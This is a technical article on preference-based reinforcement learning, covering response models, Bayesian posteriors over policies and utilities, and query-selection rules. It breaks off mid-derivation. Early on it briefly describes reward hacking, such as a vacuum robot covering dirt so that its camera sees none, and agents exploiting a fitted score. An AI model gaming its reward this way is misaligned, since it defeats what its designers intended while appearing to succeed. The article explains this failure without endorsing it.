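# Preference-based reinforcement learning from trajectory comparisons: Bayesian query models and reward modelling

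## Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns to act from a person's choices between pairs of behaviours. The person, here called the labeller, watches two attempts at a task and says which was better. A program uses these answers to estimate what the labeller wants and searches for a way to do it. The methods emerged in robotics and control research around 2011, and researchers later used them to train game-playing programs and language models.

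Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from numbers. An agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, is in some state (for a robot vacuum cleaner, its position and what its camera shows) and takes an action, such as turning left. The environment moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and a reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to the step. The rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state is its policy. Running a policy for a while produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return:

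R = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight; at γ = 1 the return is simply the sum of the rewards. Learning means finding a policy that maximizes expected return.

In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) list four problems with writing a reward function. The agent may exploit the reward, a failure known as reward hacking. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. A reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define the goal, and it is hard to do both with one set of numbers. Some events, such as the death of a patient, seem to call for an infinitely negative reward, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer picks a finite number. When several aims conflict, the reward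 fixes how much each is worth relative to the others, which nobody may know. The reward for one simulation of cancer treatment needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) note that the designers of that reward found that the numbers strongly influenced the results.

With comparisons, nobody has to invent such numbers, but reward hacking remains possible. Many of the methods fit a score to the answers and then optimise it, and an agent can exploit a mistake in a fitted score much as it can exploit one in a handwritten reward.

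Comparing two attempts at a task can be easier for a person than demonstrating the task or grading each attempt. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) considers swarms of small robots, where the goal is a behaviour of the whole swarm. Nobody knows in advance what each robot should do, and a person can hardly take one robot's place to demonstrate it, but they can still watch two runs and tell which came closer to the goal. The robot's own runs are also always feasible for its body, while a human teacher's movements may not be. Grading requires the labeller to apply the same scale from the first attempt to the last, whereas a comparison only requires them to order two attempts that are both in view.

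A drawback of comparisons is that each one provides little information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so identifying one of 1,000 equally likely policies takes at least ten answers, even if every answer is correct and every question is chosen perfectly. Akrour and colleagues put the tolerable effort at a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.

Any method of this kind needs an unknown to infer. This may be the policy the labeller has in mind, as in Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's 2012 work, or a relation that says which of two actions is better in a given state. Most often it is a score for trajectories, which can be as simple as a weighted sum of a few features or as complex as the neural network that Christiano and colleagues fitted in 2017. The method also needs a response model, which is an assumed formula for the probability that a labeller with given wishes prefers one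 trajectory to another, and an inference rule that turns the answers into an estimate. Because answers are scarce, it needs a way to choose the next question. Active query selection chooses questions by how much their answers are expected to help. Finally, the method has to turn the estimate into a policy, which takes little work if the unknown is itself a policy. If the unknown is a score, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use it as its reward.

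### Two response models

Let u(A) and u(B) be the scores of two trajectories, and let d = u(A) − u(B) be their difference. A labeller who made no mistakes would choose A whenever d is positive, but real labellers do make mistakes, presumably more often when d is close to zero.

The probit model adds random noise ε to the difference before the choice. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the labeller chooses A if d + ε is above zero. The probability of that is the probability that ε exceeds −d. The normal curve is symmetric, so this equals the probability that ε is below d:

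P(A preferred to B) = Φ(d / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this type in 1927 for judgements of sensations, and Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani brought it into machine learning in 2005. They put independent noise of size σ on each of the two scores. Variances add, so the difference then carries noise of size √2·σ and the formula becomes Φ(d / (√2·σ)). Both conventions occur in the literature, and a reported σ means little until one knows which is in use.

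The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, starts from strengths. Each option has a positive strength w, and the labeller chooses A with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Setting w = exp(u / σ) and dividing top and bottom by w(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / σ))

The log-odds of choosing A are then d / σ. Adding noise to the difference, as in the probit model, gives the same formula if the noise follows the logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. In both models σ is the scale of the noise, so choices are nearly random when the difference is much smaller than σ and rarely wrong when it is several times larger. With σ = 1, the probabilities of choosing A are as follows.

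| Score difference d | Bradley-Terry | Probit, noise on the difference | Probit, noise on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.999 | 0.983 |

At a difference of 3, the probability of a wrong answer is about 1 in 21 under the Bradley-Terry model and about 1 in 740 under the probit model with noise on the difference. Most of that gap comes from the scale of the noise, because logistic noise of scale 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.81. If the probit noise has the same standard deviation, its error rate at a difference of 3 is about 1 in 20, almost the same as Bradley-Terry's. The models differ much more in the tails. At a difference of 10, the error rate is still 1 in 22,000 under Bradley-Terry, but less than 1 in 50 million under the rescaled probit model. A single careless answer about an obvious pair can therefore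 shift a probit fit much further than a Bradley-Terry fit.

### Inference from one comparison

Suppose a labeller compares A with B once and picks A, and the unknown is the difference d. Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a probability distribution over d before any answer; take a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed answer, read as a function of d. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution over d once the answer is in:

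p(d | A chosen) ∝ exp(−d² / 2) × 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

One answer raises the probability that A really has the higher score only from 50% to about 67%, which is appropriate for so little evidence.

Methods often keep a single value instead of the whole distribution. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the value at which the posterior is highest. Setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives d = 1 / (1 + exp(d)), so d is about 0.40. The posterior mean is 0.41. A maximum-likelihood fit drops the prior and maximises the likelihood alone. With one answer, this has no finite solution, because the likelihood keeps rising as d grows. Keeping d finite then requires something else, such as a penalty on large scores or early stopping.

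If the labeller then sees the same pair again and picks B, the likelihood becomes the product of the two answers' probabilities. This product peaks at d = 0, and both estimates are 0. A method that treated each answer as a strict constraint would have no solution, since d cannot be both positive and negative.

With many comparisons, the unknown is usually a set of weights. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) describe each trajectory by a vector ψ of summed features and score it as w·ψ, so a pair's scores differ by w·(ψ(A) − ψ(B)). They put a normal prior on w and multiply it by one likelihood factor per answer. Each factor mixes the Bradley-Terry curve with a term that is 1 if the weights agree with the answer and 0 if they do not. For N answers, the curve gets weight 1/N and the agreement term gets the rest, so satisfying one more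 answer always counts for more than widening the margin on answers already satisfied. The posterior has no closed form, so they draw 100,000 samples from it, and their experiments compare acting on the most likely sample with acting on the average. The choice matters because, as Wirth and colleagues note in their survey, a direct maximum-likelihood fit is more optimistic, since it ignores how uncertain the estimate is.

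### What "inconsistent" can mean

The literature uses one word for several different troubles, and the response models above deal with only one of them.

The noise term describes random error in the labeller's answers. *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) attributes this error to the labeller's mistakes or disinterest. Repeating a question helps because the labeller may answer differently each time. If each answer is right with probability 0.73, as in the Bradley-Terry model at a difference of 1, the majority of three independent answers is right with probability 0.82.

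Systematic errors bias answers in the same direction each time. Suppose a camera angle makes a robot hand seem to hold a cup when the hand is only hovering in front of it. The labeller will prefer the false grasp every time, and so may every other labeller who sees the clip. Neither the probit nor the Bradley-Terry model has a term for this bias, so inference treats it as a real difference in score, and more answers reduce the estimate's uncertainty without correcting the bias.

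A labeller can have intransitive preferences without making a mistake, consistently preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose three walking gaits are ranked on speed, smoothness and energy use, in that order: A is 1, 2, 3; B is 2, 3, 1; C is 3, 1, 2. A labeller who prefers whichever gait ranks higher on two of the three criteria will produce this cycle. No scalar scores can reproduce it, because the three score differences around the cycle must sum to zero and so cannot all be positive. Fitted to one such cycle, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three gaits the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each comparison, even though the labeller always chooses the same way. Wirth and colleagues state in their survey that a scalar score always exists if no two trajectories are incomparable, but this example shows that the preferences must also be transitive.

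One response is to give up scores and rank policies using only pairwise comparisons between sample runs, as Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) do. They aim for the Smith set, the smallest group of policies whose members each beat every policy outside the group. For the three gaits, the Smith set contains all three, which fairly reflects the labeller's comparisons, but someone still has to choose among them.

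### Comparing actions and comparing trajectories

The first systems differed in what they compared. Cheng and colleagues compared actions within a state, building on approximate policy iteration, an older method that improves a policy by simulation. In each sampled state, the older method tries every action several times, following the current policy afterwards, and averages the returns. If one action beats all the others in a statistical test, the method stores the state and that action as a training example for a classifier, which becomes the next policy. Otherwise it discards the state. Cheng and colleagues keep every pair of actions with a clear difference, so they can still use the result that one action beats another when two better actions tie for first place. They train a separate classifier for each pair, which makes 136 classifiers for 17 actions. In a new state, each classifier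 casts a weighted vote, and the policy takes the action with the largest total.

They tested this on balancing a pole on a moving cart and on driving a car out of a steep valley, with 3, 5, 9 and 17 possible actions and 750 runs for each task. As the number of actions grew, the older method's highest success rate fell, while the pairwise method's stayed about level. In these tests, the program computed the preferences from numerical rewards instead of asking people. The results are evidence that comparing pairs wastes less simulation, but they don't show how well people would make the comparisons.

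The second experiment, on the simulated cancer treatment, uses no numerical reward. A course of treatment that the patient survives is preferred to one that the patient does not. If the patient survives both courses, one is preferred only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. Many pairs are therefore incomparable and produce no training example, but the method still works because it doesn't require a complete ordering. The policy was trained on 1,000 simulated patients and tested on 200 new ones, where it achieved a combination of average toxicity and tumour size that no random mixture of fixed doses could match.

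Action preferences are hard for a human labeller to give because they require imagining each action's long-term consequences, which a simulator could play out. Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the easiest to compare, since the labeller can see the outcomes. However, the algorithm then has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of steps led to the preference, which is known as the temporal credit assignment problem.

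Akrour and colleagues took this second approach in 2011. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the labeller ranks the demonstration against earlier ones. The program then fits an estimate of the return to the rankings, and the robot uses that estimate to find its next candidate policy. Their follow-up paper, *APRIL* (2012), explains that this method orders policies, whereas Cheng and colleagues order the actions available in the current state under the current policy.

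Neither 2011 system kept a probability distribution over what the labeller wants. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did keep one in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), but they learned from watching an agent act, not from comparisons. They place a prior on reward functions and, for each reward function, a prior on how reliably the agent pursues it. The agent picks action a with probability proportional to exp(η·Q(a)), where Q(a) is the best expected return available after a and η measures reliability. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry model again, with noise scale 1/η. Because the model allows for lapses, a policy derived from the posterior can serve the agent's own aims better than its observed behaviour does, and in their experiments it did. They did not address how to choose the next query. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli did so in 2012, using a posterior updated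 from trajectory comparisons.

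## A posterior over target policies: Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assume that the labeller has a target policy in mind for the task, and they infer that policy directly, without estimating a reward. The labeller says which of two short attempts comes closer to the target policy. The method keeps a probability distribution over what the target policy might be, updates it with these answers, and finally runs the most probable policy it has found.

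Each question, called a trajectory preference query, consists of two K-step trajectories that start from the same state, so any difference between them comes from the policies' actions and from chance. The labeller has to pick one of the two because the model doesn't allow ties. K is usually much smaller than the length of the whole task, and is 10 in most of the experiments. Akrour and colleagues' 2011 system needed longer demonstrations because it described a policy by how often it visited each kind of state, which is hard to estimate from a short run.

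### From distances to answers

The model compares two trajectories step by step. At each time t it adds the distance between the two states to the distance between the two actions, treating both as vectors of numbers:

f(A, B) = Σₜ ( ‖sₜ(A) − sₜ(B)‖ + ‖aₜ(A) − aₜ(B)‖ )

The target is a policy, and a policy may act at random, so there is no single target trajectory to measure against. The model therefore takes an average. For a candidate policy with parameters θ, let T be a trajectory that this policy produces from the query's start state. The distance from A to the candidate is

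d(A, θ) = E[ f(A, T) ]

where d now denotes a distance, not a difference between scores. If θ were the labeller's target, their answer would depend on how much closer A is than B:

f*(A, B, θ) = d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)

P(A preferred to B | θ) = Φ(f* / σ)

This is the probit model with noise on the difference, and a trajectory's score is its distance to the target with the sign reversed.

Suppose a robot moves along a line and each trajectory lasts one step. In A the robot moves 1 metre to the right, and in B it stays still. The action is the length of the step, so trajectories with step lengths x and y differ by |x − y| in action and |x − y| in final position, for a total of 2|x − y|. The target policy is either a fast one that always moves 0.75 metres or a slow one that always moves 0.375 metres. With σ = 1 and a prior probability of 0.5 for each policy, the model gives these values.

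| | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from A | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Distance from B | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| f* | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Probability that the labeller picks A | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Posterior after one answer for A | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Posterior after a second, opposite answer | 0.38 | 0.62 |

With equal priors, Bayes' theorem gives the fast policy a posterior of 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.31) = 0.73 after the first answer. If the labeller then sees the same pair again and picks B, the likelihoods become 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.13 for the fast policy and 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21 for the slow one. The model can handle the contradiction, and the fast policy's posterior falls to 0.39, below its prior of 0.5. This happens because opposite answers are most likely when the pair is nearly a toss-up, and the pair is closer to a toss-up under the slow policy. The inference is sound if the labeller errs only on close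 pairs, but if they pressed the wrong button, the update wrongly counts the slip as evidence that the pair is close.

Under the model, a fixed target policy gives each trajectory from a given start state a single score, so any cycle in the answers must be due to noise.

### Sampling from the posterior

Wilson and colleagues use softmax policies as candidates. A vector of features φ(s) describes the state, each action a has its own vector of weights θₐ, and the policy picks actions with probability

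P(a | s, θ) = exp(φ(s)·θₐ) / Σ_b exp(φ(s)·θ_b)

The prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. When all weights are zero, every action is equally likely. The prior penalises very large weights, which can make a policy almost deterministic. Adding the same vector to every action's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so with three actions and four features, only 8 of the 12 dimensions affect behaviour. The answers carry no information about the other 4, so only the prior constrains them.

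Multiplying the prior by one likelihood factor per answer gives the posterior:

p(θ | answers) ∝ p(θ) × Π Φ( f*(chosen, rejected, θ) / σ )

This distribution has no closed form. Each factor averages over the trajectories the candidate policy might produce from a start state, and normalizing the product requires integrating over all the weights, of which there are 100 in the largest experiment.

The program therefore draws samples with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a method physicists introduced in 1987 that is now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats a weight vector as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so probable policies lie in the valleys. The sampler gives the ball a random push, uses the slope to simulate its motion in small steps, and proposes its final position as the next sample. If the simulation were perfect, the ball's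 total energy would stay constant. The sampler always accepts the proposal if the energy has not risen, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger. Over many repetitions, it visits each region about in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Following the slope allows long moves that still end at probable policies, whereas random steps in 100 dimensions would mostly lead to less probable ones.

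The slope is the gradient of the log posterior. For a weight θᵢ, the prior contributes −θᵢ / 2. An answer in favour of A, with z = f* / σ, contributes

∇ log Φ(z) = [ N(z) / Φ(z) ] × [ ∇d(B, θ) − ∇d(A, θ) ] / σ

where N is the standard normal density. The ratio N(z) / Φ(z) sets how hard the answer pulls on the weights. At z = 3, where the candidate already accounts for the answer, the ratio is 0.004. At z = −3, where the answer contradicts the candidate, it is 3.3. The few answers that a candidate gets badly wrong therefore do most of the work, which is why one careless answer can distort a probit fit so much.

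What remains is the gradient of the expected distance. Changing θ changes which trajectories the candidate tends to produce, and the derivative of the average is

∇d(A, θ) = E[ f(A, T) × Σₖ ∇ log P(aₖ | sₖ, θ) ]

with the sum running over the steps of T. (The published derivation has a minus sign in front of this expression, which does not follow from the definition of d.) The environment's transition probabilities drop out because they don't depend on θ. The expectation itself has no formula, so the program estimates it by running the candidate in a simulator many times from the query's start state. Once the sampler moves to a new θ, the old runs no longer represent the candidate, and the program has to repeat them for every stored query. With 50 stored queries, 100 runs for each and 10 steps per run, a single gradient takes 50,000 simulated steps. The method thus spends a great deal of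 computation to save the labeller's time.

To choose a final policy, Wilson and colleagues generate a large set of samples and keep the one with the highest posterior density as their MAP estimate. They mention averaging over the samples as an alternative but don't test it.

### Choosing the next question

A question consists of a start state and two trajectories, so there are far too many possible questions to search. Both selection rules in the paper narrow the choice by drawing start states from a distribution that the designer supplies and trajectories from policies sampled from the current posterior. The start-state distribution may be uniform within bounds, or it may leave out useless states, such as those where a bicycle has already crashed. Sampling policies from the posterior means the labeller sees behaviour that is still plausible given the answers so far.

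The simpler rule, query by disagreement, adapts an older technique called query by committee, which requests a label for an example when two classifiers sampled from the posterior disagree about it. Query by disagreement has four steps.

1. Draw a start state, and draw two policies from the posterior.
2. Run both policies from that state several times in the simulator, and average the distance f between their trajectories.
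3. If the average exceeds a threshold t, run each policy for K steps and show the labeller the resulting pair.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 1. After a set number of failures, use the state and the two policies that disagreed most.

The threshold satisfies Φ(t / σ) = 0.95, so t is about 1.64σ. If one of the two policies is the target, and the policies and environment are deterministic, the target's own trajectory has distance zero and the other has a distance above t, so the labeller picks correctly more than 95% of the time. If the target policy is random, its own runs differ from one another, and the labeller is correct less often. In the example with the robot on a line, the fast and slow policies differ by only 0.75 after one step, which is too little for the rule to select them for a query. After two steps they differ by 1.875, which is enough.

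With this filter, the labeller doesn't have to compare trajectories that look alike. Wilson and colleagues also observed that the two policies often came from different peaks of the posterior, so one answer could be evidence against a whole group of similar policies.

The other rule, expected belief change, generates a set of candidate questions and scores each by how far the answer is expected to move the posterior. For each of the two possible answers, it estimates the variational distance between the current and updated posteriors, which is the absolute change in density integrated over all policies. The score is the average of the two distances, weighted by the current probability of each answer, and the rule selects the question with the highest score.

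The program doesn't have to run the sampler again for every imagined answer. An answer y multiplies the posterior density at θ by P(y | θ) / P(y), where P(y) is the average of P(y | θ) over the current posterior, so the existing samples are enough. Wilson and colleagues estimate the normalising constants in this ratio from policies sampled from the prior. Substituting the ratio into the weighted average also gives a much simpler expression for the same quantity:

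expected change = 2 × E| P(A preferred | θ) − P(A preferred) |

Here the expectation is over the posterior, and P(A preferred) is the average prediction. In the example, before any answer, the probability that A is preferred is 0.84 under the fast policy and 0.31 under the slow policy, with an average of 0.57. Each prediction is about 0.27 from the average, so the expected change is 0.53. It would be 1 if the two policies implied opposite answers with certainty, and 0 if they implied the same probability, even if that probability was 0.5. This rule therefore selects pairs on which the plausible targets imply different answers, whereas query by disagreement selects two plausible targets that behave differently. Neither rule accounts for whether the answer would improve the agent's final policy.

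### Results on four benchmarks

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems. In Acrobot, a two-link robot hangs by its hands and has to swing up into a balanced handstand using only torque at the hip. Mountain Car and Cart-Pole are the valley and pole-balancing tasks that Cheng and colleagues had used the year before. In Bicycle, the agent has to keep a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps by turning the handlebars and shifting the rider's weight. For each task, Wilson and colleagues designed a near-optimal target policy by hand and wrote a program to act as the labeller. The learner never saw the reward, which the experimenters used only to measure how well the MAP policy performed after a given number of answers.

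The baseline drew both policies from the prior, ignoring all earlier answers.

| Task | Policy weights | Steps per trajectory | Benefit of selecting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 12 | 10 | Small: about 25 random questions were enough |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 10 | Large: more than 500 random questions matched 50 chosen by expected belief change |
| Cart-Pole | 12 | 10 or 20 | Large |
| Bicycle | 100 | 300 | Small: the curves are hard to tell apart |

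The learner found the target policy on all four tasks, even with random questions. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except Bicycle, but it took about ten times as much computation. The paper's text gives 20 runs per curve and 10 steps for Cart-Pole, but the caption of the results figure gives 50 runs and 20 steps. The number of runs matters little for a tenfold gap like the one on Mountain Car, but it matters more for the slight lead of expected belief change over query by disagreement.

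On Mountain Car and Cart-Pole, large regions of the policy space produce almost identical behaviour. Two policies drawn from the prior often fall into such a region, and the labeller then compares two trajectories that hardly differ. Random selection also produced queries that resembled earlier ones, so each new answer added less information. Both selection rules avoid these problems because they favour pairs that differ and sample from a posterior that shifts with each answer.

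Bicycle did not benefit most from selection, although it has by far the most weights. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the start states and the length of the trajectories. From most positions, a bicycle will fall whatever the rider does, so two policies look much the same. They therefore started every trajectory close to upright. From there, 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, are enough to tell a poor policy from a better one, and the better policies were not rare. By restricting the start states, they had in effect done much of the selecting in advance.

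### The assumptions

The simulated labeller generated its preferences from the same formula, including the noise model, that the learner used for inference. The experiments therefore test the sampler and the selection rules with a response model that is exactly right. They provide no evidence that people judge trajectories by their closeness to a policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it unclear whether the method could cope with complex tasks or real human answers.

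In Mountain Car, a person's answers might depart from the formula. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so a good policy first backs up the opposite slope to gain speed. Suppose the labeller compares ten steps of the car rolling backwards with ten steps of it pushing forwards. If all they want is for the car to reach the top, they may well choose the clip in which it moves towards the top. To answer as the model assumes, they have to know that a good driver would be reversing at that moment. More generally, they have to recognise good driving at every stage, even if they couldn't drive the car themselves.

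The distance function is a further assumption, and Wilson and colleagues note that others could replace it. Theirs adds up differences in position, speed and action as plain numbers, so how much each one counts depends on its units. In the usual version of Mountain Car, position spans about 1.8 units and speed only 0.14, so differences in speed barely affect the distance unless someone rescales them. The function also compares trajectories step by step. If a walking robot is half a stride out of step with the target, its left leg is forward whenever the target's right leg is forward, and the formula puts the two far apart, although most people would see the same walk. Because distances add up over the steps, the same σ generally implies fewer errors in a trajectory of 300 steps than in one of 10.

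Averaging over a random target can produce odd rankings too. Suppose the target policy passes one metre to the left of the middle of a puddle half the time and one metre to the right otherwise. The left path is 0 metres from half of the target's paths and 2 metres from the rest, an average of 1. A path through the middle of the puddle is always 1 metre away, so the model rates the two paths equally, although the target policy never goes through the puddle.

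In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) keep the idea of closeness but do without the simulator. They compare the action recorded at each state in a segment with the action the policy would choose, and average the differences. They train a single policy to be closer to preferred segments than to rejected ones, using the Bradley-Terry curve instead of the probit, and they keep no posterior. For each task, they collected or reused between 100 and 500 human answers, trained a predictor on them, and used it to label many more pairs. On simulated walking, hand and kitchen tasks, the resulting policies did as well as or better than those from methods that fit a reward first. This is evidence that closeness can work as a training objective with human answers, but it doesn't show that the people who answered were comparing each clip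 with a target policy.

An and colleagues also point out that their basic score depends only on the difference between the two distances. The same is true of f*. A candidate at distances 1 and 2 from the chosen and rejected trajectories has the same likelihood as one at distances 11 and 12, which resembles neither. An and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the distance to the rejected segment by a factor below 1, so that moving away from both segments lowers the score. Wilson and colleagues' method has no such term, so a distant candidate can stay plausible until a question compares behaviour like its own with something closer to the target.

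Every question also requires the environment to start twice from the same chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a physical robot. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a paper on learning from short segments, count this as a limitation of the method because some environments do not allow it. The start states must also be informative, and Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) object in *Programming by Feedback* that choosing such states takes considerable knowledge of the task. Their own method needed fewer questions on Cart-Pole and Bicycle.

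The model also can't score any trajectory higher than an exact match with the target policy, because a distance can't fall below zero. If the target robot moves 0.75 metres per step, a robot that moves 1 metre scores no higher than one that moves 0.5 metres, even if the labeller wanted speed and settled on 0.75 only because they didn't know the robot could go faster. With Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's posterior over rewards, an agent could do better than the behaviour it learned from. To do the same with comparisons, a method has to infer what makes one trajectory better than another, and then search for behaviour that the labeller may never have imagined.

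## A posterior over utilities and the labeller's competence: Akrour and colleagues, 2011 to 2014

Akrour and colleagues built a method of this kind in stages between 2011 and 2014. They call a trajectory's score its utility. The 2011 system fits a single utility to the labeller's answers. *APRIL* (2012) adds a rule for choosing the next trajectory to show. *Interactive Robot Education* (2013) and *Programming by Feedback* (2014) keep a posterior over utilities and model the labeller's errors.

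### Scoring behaviour instead of parameters

The 2011 system was meant for swarm robots that have neither a good simulator nor a map, so it describes a trajectory only by what the robot recorded. At every time step, the robot logs its sensor readings and motor commands. The program sorts these records into clusters and opens a new cluster when a record differs from every existing cluster by more than a set threshold. Nobody has to label the clusters as "near a wall" or "at the goal". A trajectory becomes a vector u that lists the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. Its utility is w·u, where each weight in w is the amount by which time in that cluster counts for or against the trajectory.

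The labeller reacts to what the robot does, so a simple function of behaviour has a better chance of matching their preferences than a simple function of the policy's parameters. Learning the utility directly from those parameters, here the 121 weights of a small neural network, is hard because a tiny change in one weight can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up in another part of the maze. Two almost identical networks can then deserve very different scores, and a few dozen answers are far too few to learn a function that changes so abruptly.

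Akrour and colleagues tested a utility over behaviour and a utility over network weights on a simulated robot that had to cross a maze. A program acted as the labeller and preferred the run that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. With the utility over behaviour, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. A search that used the labeller's preferences directly, with no learned utility, needed 140, and the utility over network weights was no faster than that direct search. In this version, the labeller places each new trajectory in a ranking of all the earlier ones, so 39 demonstrations can take more than 150 pairwise comparisons.

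The program fits the weights with a ranking support vector machine, which solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·(chosenᵢ − rejectedᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each answer adds a soft constraint that the chosen trajectory should score at least 1 more than the rejected one. The slack ξᵢ measures how far the fit falls short of that margin, and C controls how strongly the objective penalises the shortfall. The first term favours small weights. If the labeller gives two opposite answers about the same pair, the two slacks add up to at least 2 whatever the weights are. Scoring one trajectory above the other cannot reduce the total below 2, so with no other answers the first term leads the fit to give both the same score.

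The result is a single weight vector with no measure of its uncertainty, and it gives zero weight to any cluster the robot has not yet visited. Maximising this utility alone would not reward exploration, so the 2011 system adds a bonus for trajectories that visit different clusters from earlier ones. It adjusts the size of the bonus by how often new demonstrations are improvements.

### Expected utility of selection

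APRIL replaces the bonus with a criterion that Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had studied for recommendation systems. Let u* be the best trajectory so far and u a candidate to show next. Once the labeller has compared them, the agent can keep whichever one they prefer. The value of showing u is therefore

EUS(u) = E[ max( w·u, w·u* ) ]

where the average runs over the weight vectors that are still plausible. This is the expected utility of selection.

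Suppose two utilities fit the answers so far equally well, and u* scores 0.5 under both. Candidate X scores 0.6 under both, while candidate Y scores 0.9 under one and 0.2 under the other. X has the higher average score, 0.6 against 0.55. But if the labeller rejects Y, the agent still has u*, so the expected utility of selection is 0.6 for X and (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7 for Y, and the agent shows Y. Wilson and colleagues' expected belief change would also favour Y, because both utilities predict the same answer about X. The two criteria differ when an answer would reveal a lot about the utility without leading to better behaviour, because only belief change rewards such a question.

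One could look further ahead and choose questions by their expected posterior utility, which measures how good the best of all possible trajectories would be after each answer. This requires solving two control problems for every candidate question. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that if the labeller makes no errors, the best question under the criterion that needs less computation is also a best question under expected posterior utility.

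Averaging over all plausible weight vectors still takes a lot of computation with hundreds of clusters, so Akrour and colleagues approximate the average. For each candidate, APRIL solves the support vector problem twice, once as if the labeller had preferred the candidate and once as if they had preferred u*. It uses each solution in place of all the weight vectors that imply that answer. It uses the inverse of the minimised objective as a proxy for the answer's probability, since a high objective value means that the answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones.

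They tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on the simulated cancer treatment, again with programs as labellers. In the cancer task, the program chose the trajectory with the lower sum of final tumour size and toxicity, so every pair was comparable, unlike in Cheng and colleagues' version. The main rival was inverse reinforcement learning, which learned from an expert trajectory. It found an optimal policy after two rounds on the cancer task and seven on Mountain Car, and APRIL caught up after about 15 comparisons on both. In their talk *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013) concluded that demonstrating the target behaviour is worth about 15 bits of feedback, an estimate that comes from labellers who never err.

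### Comparing with the best trajectory so far

In APRIL and its successors, the robot shows one new trajectory at a time, and the labeller says whether it is better than the best one so far. Akrour and colleagues explain in *Interactive Robot Education* that this halves what the labeller has to watch, because they have already seen the other trajectory, and lets the program search over single policies instead of pairs. Always including the best trajectory so far may rule out the best possible question, but the loss should be modest. If the labeller makes no errors, pairing the trajectory of highest expected utility with its best partner achieves at least 75% of the optimal expected posterior utility. The best trajectory so far is usually close to the one of highest expected utility, though the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

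This format relies on the labeller's memory, since they compare what they see now with what they recall. It also makes mistakes hard to detect. Every question introduces a new trajectory, so no pair comes up twice and the answers can never form a cycle. If the labeller wrongly prefers a worse trajectory, it becomes the new standard of comparison. The program can detect a mistake only if no weights fit all the answers well, and with more clusters than answers, some weights usually do. APRIL assumes that at least one utility agrees with every answer.

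### A threshold for mistakes

In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report that in trials on a physical robot they could no longer ignore errors in the answers, and that they made some of these errors themselves as labellers. They therefore turned to a Bayesian model in which the weight vector w has length 1 and, before any answers, every direction is equally likely. Fixing the length sets the scale of the utility, so the size of the noise has a definite meaning.

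Let z = w·(A − B) be the margin by which A beats B under the utility w. The labeller has a threshold δ. If the margin exceeds δ in either direction, they always choose the better trajectory. Within the threshold, the probability of choosing A rises in a straight line:

P(A preferred to B | w, δ) = 1/2 + z / (2δ) for |z| ≤ δ

This is 1/2 when the trajectories are equally good and reaches 0 or 1 at the threshold. Nobody knows δ, so the model takes it to be uniform between 0 and a maximum M and averages over it. For a positive margin z below M, thresholds from 0 to z give a certain answer, and thresholds from z to M give the straight line:

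P = (1/M) × [ ∫₀ᶻ 1 dδ + ∫_z^M (1/2 + z / (2δ)) dδ ]

= (1/M) × [ z + (M − z)/2 + (z/2) log(M/z) ]

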